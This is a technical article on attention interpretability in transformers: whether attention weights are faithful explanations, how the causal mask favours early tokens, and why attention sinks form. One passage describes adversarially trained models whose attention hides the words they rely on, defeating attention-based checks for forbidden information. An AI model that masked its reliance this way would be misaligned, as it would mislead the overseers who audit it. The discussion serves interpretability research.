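Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They retrained the classifiers with uniform weights, so that every word counted equally, and compared the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. They excluded both datasets from the debate because, they argued, attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't depend on it.

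They next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The models' attention was similar on short film-review sentences from the SST dataset but differed considerably on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less remarkable.

For a fairer adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. For each text its loss was

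$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where *a* is the adversary, *b* the original model, *ŷ* a prediction and *α* a set of attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the predictions are, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, does the same for the weights. A larger *λ* rewards the adversary more for attending elsewhere. Since one set of parameters had to work for every text, it had far less freedom than the search for weights text by text.

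The adversary still succeeded. On IMDB, with *λ* at 0.001, it reached an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original model, and the average divergence between their attention weights was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. Bastings and Filippova mention a related method that trains a model to place little attention on chosen words, even though it demonstrably still relies on them. Such models are a problem for anyone who wants to use attention to check whether a system relies on forbidden information.

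Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention as an explanation comes from a test in which they gave attention weights to a simpler model. This model processed each word without access to its neighbours and had to combine the words using the weights it was given.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
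| BiLSTM, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights did worse than uniform ones on both sets of film reviews but better on the hospital notes, though on the diabetes notes they fell far short of the BiLSTM's. So ordinary training tends to direct attention to informative words, and the weights aren't arbitrary.

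The test shows that the highlighted words help a second model, but not that the weights are faithful to the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves call this a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the model. The IMDB adversary classified reviews as well as the original did, even though its weights reduced the word-by-word model's score to 0.700, presumably because its vectors had gathered evidence from other words. Its attention weights correctly showed which positions it read but were a poor guide to which words mattered. The same could happen to a lesser degree in a model that wasn't trained to produce misleading weights.

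### What the explanation is for

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Bastings and Filippova thought researchers should be more specific and state who will use the explanation and for what. They found that the goal in most papers, often unstated, was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. They saw no argument for using attention for that goal, because methods such as gradients usually follow the computation from the input words to the chosen output, while an attention weight describes one step in between.

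Attention may be better suited to other purposes. Bastings and Filippova mention an experiment in which people completed a task faster with the help of attention that researchers had trained on human annotations. Such an attention map may be useful without revealing how the model works. They also consider attention's role inside a model a perfectly good research subject. Their position seems to me the most useful of the four because it replaces a dispute about the word "explanation" with a comparison between methods that serve the same purpose.

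### What carries over to decoder-only models

The argument from mixing also applies to causal transformers, and many layers make it stronger. In a BiLSTM, the vector at any position could hold information from the whole text, but the causal mask limits the vector at position *j* to information from tokens up to *j*. The vector at the first position therefore depends only on the first token at every depth, while the vector at the last position may contain information from the entire text.

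The experiments with alternative weights are harder to apply to deep transformers. Jain and Wallace could change the weights and keep everything else fixed because their attention layer came just before the output. In a deep transformer, this is possible only near the end. Changing the attention in layer 3 alters the vectors from which layer 4 computes its queries and keys, so the later attention weights change too. Bastings and Filippova report an argument that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it in isolation. That seems too strict, since an experiment can still measure the total effect of the change, but the changes in later layers do make that effect harder to attribute to one set of weights.

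A small effect from shuffling one head's weights is also weaker evidence in a decoder-only model, because the other heads, the feed-forward layers or the residual connection may have supplied the same information. Jain and Wallace's classifiers had no such routes around their single attention layer. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so alternative weights must reproduce far more numbers than in a two-way classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that even in the original experiments, shuffling had more effect on questions about CNN articles than on the simpler tasks.

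The comparison with uniform weights also needs a different form. Attention as a whole is indispensable in a transformer, because nothing else moves information between positions. According to Bastings and Filippova, uniform weights badly damage machine translation, while random weights hardly affect text classification. For a large model, it is more sensible to ask whether a particular head needs its learned weights. Training eight copies of the whole model, or an adversary of the same size, would be too expensive for most researchers. The question of what the explanation is for stays the same.

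### Moving attention in causal models

The 2019 results come from models that hardly anyone now deploys, so direct tests on causal transformers would be valuable. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) attempts this with small decoder-only models of 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Average attention in these models falls steeply with distance, and Dangal and Shakya investigated whether this limits how well the models use earlier text. They suspected that function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, help pass information along.

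To test this, they added a constant *δ* to the attention score of every function token, in all layers and heads, before the softmax. Setting *δ* = 2 multiplies the exponential of the score by about 7.4. The final weight grows much less, partly because the other function tokens' scores rise by the same amount and the weights must sum to 1.

Dangal and Shakya then checked that attention had really moved, since the null result would be hard to interpret otherwise. They report a relative increase of 16 to 24 per cent, but the weights remained small. The average weight on a function token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller of two LLaMA models.

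The benefits Dangal and Shakya had expected mostly did not appear. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model showed no improvement that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40 to 90. They conclude that average attention largely describes how a model processes context and doesn't drive that processing.

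I would not rely much on this experiment, though its conclusion may well be right. The percentage points refer to "degradation", which Dangal and Shakya don't define for this test. Earlier in the study, they use the word for the fall in attention between a distance of five tokens and a larger one. If it has the same meaning here, the experiment measured the effect of attention on attention and didn't measure the model's behaviour. They also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. They concede that an attention sink could have absorbed the bonus at longer distances, where the null results matter most.

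Their second test did measure behaviour. The models read four statements about invented names, separated by filler text, and then a cue for one of the names. A model succeeded in a trial if it ranked the right name above the other three, which happens by chance a quarter of the time. With 80 tokens between the statement and the cue, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5 per cent. Average attention at that distance had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 90 per cent in LLaMA.

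The model whose attention fell more also retrieved less, which looks to me like what we would expect if attention and retrieval were linked, though Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. Two models are too few to establish a link, but this result isn't evidence against one. The results within each model support their view better. Between 10 and 80 tokens, success rose from 36.0 to 84.0 per cent in OPT-1.3B and from 35.5 to 58.5 per cent in LLaMA, while average attention fell. However, the statements were also spaced further apart at longer distances, which may have made the names easier to distinguish.

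### A position with little attention and a large effect

A clearer mismatch comes from a transformer that isn't causal. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer encoder on a problem in number theory. The model receives 128 numbers computed from an elliptic curve, a kind of equation, and predicts whether a property of the curve called its rank is 0 or 1. It makes this prediction from a classification token placed before the numbers. With a causal mask, that token could attend only to itself and would receive no information about the curve.

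Konda measured the importance of each position by activation patching. He ran the model on a curve of rank 1 but replaced the vector at one position with the vector from a curve of rank 0. A patch effect of 1 means the replacement moved the output all the way to its value for the rank-0 curve, and an effect of 0 means the output did not change. He averaged the results over 200 pairs of curves.

| Position | Patch effect | Attention from the classification token, one first-layer head |
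|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention from this head. Of the positions listed, position 11 received the most attention, but its effect was too small to rank in the top ten. Attention did reflect the broader difference between prime-numbered positions and the others. Across 50 trained models, 198 of 200 first-layer heads attended more to the prime-numbered positions, which fits the mathematics because the numbers at those positions determine the rest.

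The attention column shows only one of the four heads in that layer, so another head may have attended more strongly to position 31. The largest effect is only 3.4 per cent of the gap between the two outputs, so no position matters much by itself. Still, the formula for a head makes a mismatch between attention and patching unsurprising. Attention measures the share a position receives, while patching measures how much the output depends on the difference between two particular vectors at that position. A position can receive a large share and contribute nearly the same thing for both ranks. Decoder-only models apply the same formula to the positions the causal mask leaves visible, so the mask would not prevent this kind of mismatch.

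### Where one head reads

None of these results affects the more modest claim that an attention weight shows where a head reads, which is true by construction. Problems arise when people generalize about a head's behavior from a few examples, or assume that the position it reads represents the token printed there.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that Anthropic built to avoid this. It collects examples of an attention head's behaviour from a broad sample of ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model.

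One early head was known for helping the model track the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two pieces the model splits a year into, such as "1" and "776". Its activations for the three behaviours formed separate clusters. This description was still incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, a pattern no one had noticed from the examples.

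A second head was known for picking out the right answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seems to have the more general function of finding content that the model has already marked as relevant and is about to repeat, though Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced.

A third head, active mainly on the names of places and people, shows how a heat-map can mislead. In one text, 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", went to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". A heat-map alone would have suggested that the word "a" was important, or that the head was behaving at random. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a"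 dropped to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median was 0.27.

This suggested that the head detects places that don't belong together. In 185 test sentences, five cities were listed as belonging to one country, but one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does. The word "a" is also an example of the mixing problem from 2019, in a far larger model. The weight indicated the correct position, but the word labelling that position didn't match the content there.

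### Controls for removing heads

Researchers have to intervene on a head to find out whether it matters to an output. One way is to ablate the head, or a group of heads that seem to work together. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) call the move from visualising heads to intervening on them a paradigm shift.

A drop in performance after removing a group of attention heads doesn't prove much by itself, because losing almost any group may harm the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) therefore compares the chosen group with a matched group of heads picked at random. If removing eight chosen heads lowered accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, and removing eight random ones lowered it to 65 per cent, only 5 of the 30 points would be specific to the chosen heads. Serrano and Smith removed a random sentence for the same purpose. On Amazon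 reviews, this changed the decision in 5.4 per cent of texts, compared with 10.3 per cent when they removed the sentence with the most attention, so removing a sentence at random produced about half of the apparent effect of attention.

Xu's procedure uses attention patterns only to help choose which heads to test. It first ranks heads by how many directions their outputs effectively spread over, without using labels or gradients. It then keeps the heads that show an attention pattern relevant to the task. Finally, it compares these heads with random ones, and only this comparison supports a causal claim.

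The HeadVis results suggest a further control, measuring an ablation's effect on text unrelated to the task. Removing the line-width head should disturb the model's handling of years and long words as well as line breaks, and an experiment that tested only line breaks would miss this. Such checks have become easier to plan because HeadVis now covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

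## How the causal mask favours early tokens

Even a causal transformer whose attention heads had no preferences would produce uneven attention maps. Suppose that all the scores before the softmax are equal. Each position then divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can see, so position *i* gives 1/*i* to each of them, including itself. For the four tokens of "Data visualization empowers", every head in every layer has the matrix

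$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

If attention were uniform over the visible tokens, the text would affect an attribution only through its length. The resulting scores, determined by the mask and the architecture, form the position profile. Each method of building an attention map has its own position profile, and some are much more uneven than others.

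### One layer

The most basic method takes the last row of one matrix, which gives each token the same weight, 0.25. The mask therefore does not favour early tokens in a single last row. Trained models often put a large weight on the first token in that row, but this comes from learned attention sinks.

Averaging over the querying positions gives a very different profile:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Data:}&\quad \tfrac14\big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\big)=0.521\\ \text{visualization:}&\quad \tfrac14\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\big)=0.271\\ \text{em:}&\quad \tfrac14\big(\tfrac13+\tfrac14\big)=0.146\\ \text{powers:}&\quad \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=0.063\end{aligned}$$

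"Data" gets more than eight times as much attention as "powers", partly because all four positions can attend to it, while only the last can attend to "powers". Early positions also divide their attention among fewer tokens, so each weight is larger. Averaging each column over only the positions that can attend to the token corrects for the first effect and gives 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, so "Data" still gets twice as much as "powers".

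### Several layers

In a model with two of these layers, the last position reads equally from all four positions in the second layer. But by then position 2 holds half "Data" and half "visualization", and position 3 holds a third of each of the first three tokens. Multiplying the two matrices gives a last row of

$$\tfrac14(1,0,0,0)+\tfrac14\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0\big)+\tfrac14\big(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0\big)+\tfrac14\big(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\big)=(0.521,\ 0.271,\ 0.146,\ 0.063).$$

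The numbers are the same as in the single-layer average, because a flat last row simply averages the rows of the layer below.

The causal mask favours early tokens because they have more routes to the last position. "Data" can reach it in two layers through any of the four positions, while "powers" is already there and has only one route, which is to stay in place. With ten layers, "Data" has 220 routes and "powers" still has one. Every position passes on some information from "Data" at every layer, and the first position passes on only that.

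Residual connections work against this by keeping a token's information in place. Rollout's half share for them turns *M* into ½*I* + ½*M*, and over two layers this becomes

$$\big(\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 M\big)^2=\tfrac14 I+\tfrac12 M+\tfrac14 M^2,$$

and the last row is

$$\tfrac14(0,0,0,1)+\tfrac12(0.25,0.25,0.25,0.25)+\tfrac14(0.521,0.271,0.146,0.063)=(0.255,\ 0.193,\ 0.161,\ 0.391).$$

The profile is now high at both ends. A quarter of the total comes from the route that bypasses attention in both layers, and all of it is assigned to "powers".

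| Profile of the last position | Data | visualization | em | powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Three layers, attention only | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Two layers, attention share 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| Ten layers, attention share 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
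| Ten layers, attention share 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.459 |

Giving the residual connection half the weight in each layer only delays the concentration on "Data", and after ten layers the rise at the end of the sequence is gone. If attention gets a tenth of the weight in each layer instead, both ends are still high after ten layers. The shape of a rollout map on a deep model can therefore depend heavily on the residual share, which rollout fixes by convention.

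Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias in decoders and, to correct it, suggested that "we should first normalize based on the receptive field of attention", which is the set of tokens a position can attend to. They gave no formula, but one way to do this would be to divide each score by the position profile.

In the earlier example, "The cat sat", averaging the weights over all querying positions and both layers gave about (0.52, 0.38, 0.10), which made "The" look most important. Uniform attention would have given (0.61, 0.28, 0.11), so "The" received less than it would have from the mask alone, and only "cat" received more. Rollout with a half residual share gave (0.20, 0.38, 0.42) and ranked "sat" first. Its position profile, the result it gives under uniform attention, is (0.32, 0.24, 0.44), so again only "cat" scored above the profile. The two maps disagreed about the top token largely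 because their position profiles differ.

### Collapse onto the first token

The four-token calculation assumes equal scores, but trained heads don't attend uniformly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that the drift towards the first token doesn't require equal scores. They treat the mask as a graph with arrows from each token to every position that can attend to it, and add up all the routes through the layers.

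Their theorem covers a model with one attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward layers. It assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size at every depth, and that the product of the value matrices does too, so that the vectors can't grow without limit. The scores are then bounded, and softmax gives every visible token at least some minimum weight *ε* in every layer. Let *P<sub>ij</sub>* be the share of input token *j* at position *i* after *t* + 1 layers. For every token after the first,

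$$P_{ij}\le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^{t},$$

where *C* is a constant below 1. As the number of layers grows, all these shares go to zero and the first token's share goes to 1.

If we trace the information backwards from the last position, each layer leads to the same position or an earlier one. From any position at or after *j*, each layer moves at least (*j* − 1)*ε* of the weight to positions before *j*, and the mask prevents it from coming back. In the uniform four-token model, *ε* is 0.25, so each layer must move at least a quarter of the remaining weight onto "Data". The second layer moves 36 per cent and the third 42 per cent.

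The theorem is much less useful for predicting how a particular model behaves. If a position can see 1,000 tokens, the smallest of its weights can't exceed 0.001. The guaranteed loss for the second token is then at most 0.1 per cent per layer, which hardly matters in a model with 80 layers. The concentration may happen much faster, but the proof doesn't show how fast.

The mask affects where the weight collects and how quickly. With a sliding window, where each position can attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the weight still moves to the first token of the whole text, but more slowly. If the first few tokens can all attend to each other, the weight collects on that group. Wu and colleagues connect this with earlier observations that attention sinks appear at the same places. The match suggests a link, but an attention sink is a large weight in a single attention row, and the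 accumulation they prove can happen even when every row spreads its weight evenly over the tokens the mask allows.

### The pull of positional encodings

Most models also have positional encodings that make attention depend on the distance between tokens. One kind, called ALiBi, subtracts *m* times the distance from each score, so recent tokens get larger weights. Wu and colleagues show that over *t* + 1 layers, the cumulative weight on a token at distance *x* is proportional, up to constant factors, to

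$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes, which grow in number with distance, while the exponential reduces the weight of long routes. Their product peaks at a distance of about *t*/(*e<sup>m</sup>* − 1). With *m* = 0.8, the value used in the paper's experiments, the peak is about 7 tokens back after ten layers and 24 tokens back after thirty. In a text shorter than that, the product is highest at the first token. The constant factors can differ between tokens, so the true peak may lie elsewhere, but the formula shows that adding layers favours distant tokens while the exponential favours nearby ones.

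RoPE, a more common encoding, rotates the queries and keys by angles that grow with their positions, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. RoPE is harder to analyse, and Wu and colleagues assume that the model mainly uses the slowest rotations, as other researchers had observed in practice. Under this and some further conditions, RoPE also favours nearby tokens, but much more weakly than ALiBi, because the slowest rotation is only about 0.0001 radians per token. Adding layers again shifts the balance towards the start of the sequence.

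They tested these predictions on small attention-only networks. The input was a list of eight labelled items followed by a query item, and the network had to give the label of the listed item from the same class as the query. In training, the right item was equally likely to be at any position. For testing, they placed identical items at two positions and compared accuracy when the earlier one had the right label with accuracy when the later one did. Deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly with every positional encoding they tried. ALiBi reduced this preference considerably and RoPE less, as predicted.

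### Before any training

Uniform attention is a fair approximation of a model that nobody has trained yet. With random parameters, the dot product of a query and a key is zero on average, so no visible token has a systematic advantage. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives an exact formula for this case. In a text of *n* tokens, after *H* layers without residual connections, token *j* has the share

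$$(M^H)_{n,j}=\binom{n-1}{j-1}\sum_{m=j}^{n}(-1)^{m-j}\binom{n-j}{m-j}\frac{1}{m^H}.$$

For "Data" in the four-token text, this equals 1 − 3/2<sup>*H*</sup> + 3/3<sup>*H*</sup> − 1/4<sup>*H*</sup>, or 0.521 for two layers and 0.997 for ten.

The formula becomes simpler in long texts. Let *x* = *j*/*n* be a token's relative position, from near 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The weight around *x*, compared with an even spread, approaches

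$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac1x\Big)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer of uniform attention and no residual connections, the density of weight is 1 at every position *x*, measured as a fraction of the text's length. With two layers it is ln(1/*x*), which exceeds 1 only in the first 37 per cent of the text. The first tenth of the text receives 10 per cent of the total weight with one layer, 33 per cent with two, 60 per cent with three and 80 per cent with four. A few layers are therefore enough to concentrate most of the weight near the start of a long text.

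Chowdhury then adds residual connections by replacing *M* with (1 − *α*)*I* + *αM*, where *α* is the attention share, as in the table above. The last token now has an extra (1 − *α*)<sup>*H*</sup> that never passes through attention. Chowdhury describes this as a solid anchor at the end of the text, but its size depends heavily on *α*. In a 24-layer model it is 8 per cent of the total if *α* is 0.1, and less than a ten-millionth if *α* is 0.5.

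To test the theory, Chowdhury gave a 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, random parameters and measured how strongly the last position's final vector responded to small changes at each of 2,048 input positions. The response was high at both ends and low in the middle. Its rank correlation with the theory was 0.99, but almost any curve that falls steadily from the first token would also correlate highly. The Wasserstein distance, the average distance the weight must move to turn one profile into the other, is better evidence, and it was only 0.02. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, as expected, because rotating random queries and keys leaves them just as random.

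The trained version of the same model, tested on 200 texts, kept the broad U-shape and added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents, peaks appeared at the joins in the trained model but not in the random one. The highest response was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards. Training made sensitivity depend partly on the text, but it also made the positional pattern more pronounced. These are measurements of sensitivity, so they don't show what either model's attention map would look like.

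### Measuring the residual share

If the attention share matters so much, it would be better to measure it than to assume it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, do this for each layer. They compare the vectors before attention, *X*, the output of the attention heads, *Y*, and their sum, *X* + *Y*, and set

$$\lambda=\frac{\|X+Y\|+\|Y\|-\|X\|}{2\,\|X+Y\|},$$

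where the bars stand for overall length. This is a Shapley value for two players, attention and the residual connection. If *X* has length 10 and *Y* has length 1 and they are at right angles, attention gets about 0.05, a tenth of what rollout would assume.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that additional layers of causal attention move weight towards early tokens, while a larger residual share and an encoding that favours recent tokens move it towards the end. They assume that, for every *k*, later positions never give the first *k* tokens a larger total share of attention than earlier positions do. Uniform attention satisfies this assumption, since position *i* gives *k*/*i* to the first *k* tokens. The attention patterns they average over many texts very nearly satisfy it too. A single head on a single text can easily violate it, for example by attending from the last word back to the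 first, so the results describe average behaviour better than they describe any single heat-map.

They also change the conclusion of the collapse theorem. Later tokens keep some of the weight if the sum of the layers' attention shares stays below a fixed limit however many layers are added, as with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If the sum grows without limit, as it does with any fixed share above zero, all the weight still ends up on the first token. A real model has a finite number of layers, so its measured shares can't settle which case applies. In practice, the useful quantity is the total amount of attention mixing across those layers.

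Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten trained models on three collections of 256-token texts, giving 30 settings. For each setting, they computed an average profile and compared it with the average gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input token. They measured the difference as the Wasserstein distance divided by the text's length. The mean was 0.62 for attention without residual connections, 0.60 for rollout's half share and 0.09 for the measured shares, about 85 per cent lower than either. The half share was hardly better than leaving out the residual connections because, over dozens of layers, both put most of the weight near the first token.

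The advantage is less consistent in longer texts. The table gives the distances for six of the models on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Layers | Half share, 256 tokens | Measured share, 256 tokens | Half share, 2,048 tokens | Measured share, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B (ALiBi) | 30 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| MPT 7B (ALiBi) | 32 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 7B (ALiBi) | 36 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
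| MPT 30B (ALiBi) | 48 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (RoPE) | 28 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (RoPE) | 64 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

In the three shallower ALiBi models, the half share does almost as well as the measured share at 2,048 tokens. ALiBi keeps most steps short, so thirty-odd layers are probably too few to carry the weight back to the start. The measured share is still clearly better in the other three models.

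Two further checks support the result. The methods ranked in the same order when the effect of blanking out each token was used instead of gradients, with mean distances of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The blank-out and gradient profiles differed from each other by 0.06, so the best method could not fit much better. Herasimchyk and colleagues also multiplied the attention output of six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how the weight at each end of the text would change. They got the direction right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

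The measurements also show that early tokens in these models affect the output more than middle tokens do, on average, so a map isn't wrong just because it gives early tokens some advantage. Plain rollout, however, greatly exaggerates that advantage. The average effect of each position is much the same for any text of the same length, so even an accurate profile of these averages can't explain why the model responded to one text differently from another.

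### Where the accounts disagree

Researchers disagree most sharply about how much of the U-shape comes from training. Chowdhury calls the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues partly circular, because they describe an architectural bias but measure the attention shares in trained models. This is a fair objection to the word "architectural", but it doesn't undermine the fit, since the shares are calculated without any measurements of influence. The objection also applies less to the ALiBi models, for which Herasimchyk and colleagues set all content scores to zero and kept only the mask and ALiBi's fixed slopes. For the RoPE models they had to use averages of what trained heads move, so those results can't separate architecture from learning. Chowdhury's *α* is also a fitted parameter, though the predicted shape doesn't otherwise depend on training.

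The two theories also predict different shapes. Under uniform attention the rise at the end is one token wide, but it is broader in the trained models. Chowdhury attributes this to training, which spreads the effect over the last 10 to 15 per cent of the text. Herasimchyk and colleagues reproduce the broader rise in ALiBi models without any content scores, which suggests that the encoding can also produce it, so each explanation may be right for different models.

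Wu and colleagues give training data a larger role. Their small networks had U-shaped accuracy only when the right answer in the training data was usually at the beginning or the end. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, a network trained on such data learned to favour the first position but not the last. These results contradict the other two studies less directly than they seem to. Wu and colleagues measured whether a network found the right answer, while the other studies measured sensitivity to each input, and a model can be sensitive to a token without using it well.

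Chowdhury presents the U-shape as inevitable in deep causal transformers. Huan and Yuan (2026) reject this in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They show mathematically that the mask can amplify the influence of early positions and that residual connections can preserve the influence of the final positions, but that neither forces a U-shape by itself. The outcome also depends on the learned parameters, the text and how the model computes its output from the final vectors. Their simulations used only 48 positions, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on the simulations.

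A three-token example from Herasimchyk and colleagues supports Huan and Yuan. The third position gives 0.98 of its attention to the second, and the second gives 0.99 to itself. In an approximation that treats depth as continuous, a moderate amount of mixing produces a profile of about (0.02, 0.84, 0.14), with most of the weight on the middle token. The mask still shifts weight towards the first token, but so slowly that most of it would get there only after far more mixing. Learned attention can thus hide the mask's effect at any realistic depth, and a trained model's map need not resemble the position profile.

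## Why trained models attend to the first token

Heads in a trained causal transformer often give most of their attention to the first token, even when it is only "The" or a line break. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such a token an attention sink. They averaged Llama-2-7B's pre-softmax attention scores over 256 short sentences and found the pattern in all but the bottom two layers.

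A sink is a large attention weight, such as 0.9, in a single row of a single head, and it develops only during training. The mask's bias towards early tokens, by contrast, needs no training and leaves the last row flat.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the sink rate, which is the percentage of heads that have a sink. A head has a sink if the weight it gives the first token, averaged over all positions, exceeds 0.3. Averaging over positions brings back some of the mask's bias toward the first token, but in a 64-token text uniform attention gives a mean of only 0.07. In a nine-token text it gives 0.31, so every head of an untrained model would count as having a sink, and sink rates for very short texts therefore mean little.

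Gu and colleagues compared sink rates on ordinary text, random tokens, and a single token repeated throughout. The table gives the rates in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Sinks are nearly as common in nonsense as in ordinary text, so they can't depend much on meaning. They disappear in models with RoPE when the input is a single repeated token, because the token produces the same vector at every position, so no position stands out and the attention spreads. GPT-2's position vectors keep the first position distinguishable even then.

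### A head with nothing to fetch

The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to attend to. For example, a head that has learned to connect pronouns with names has nothing to look up at a position without a pronoun. If it spread its weights evenly there, it would add an average of all the visible value vectors to the residual stream, which could disturb what other heads have written. Putting nearly all the weight on one token with a very short value vector does less damage because it adds almost nothing. The first token can serve this purpose at every position because it is the only token visible from all of them.

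Measurements by Gu and colleagues in LLaMA3-8B fit this account. The first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as most queries, so the dot products are still large.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help a model avoid over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. Their argument explains why it can be useful for a head to do nothing, and it complements the softmax account of why such a head appears to attend strongly to the first token.

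### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models, with ten layers of eight heads, on 5 billion tokens. The attention sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and grew to a rate of 18.2 per cent. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened the sink, and with much less training data it disappeared. Instruction tuning changed the rate by less than one percentage point in the three LLaMA models they compared, but lowered it from 97.5 to 88.3 per cent in Mistral.

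The training data also affected where the sink formed. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the rate rose to 27.0 per cent. When they replaced the first two, the sink moved mostly to the second token. The sink also formed on a fixed token placed second or third. Visibility can't explain these moves, since the first token was equally visible in every case.

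### Changing the softmax

If sinks arise because the weights must sum to 1, relaxing that rule should remove them. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, added 1 to the denominator:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

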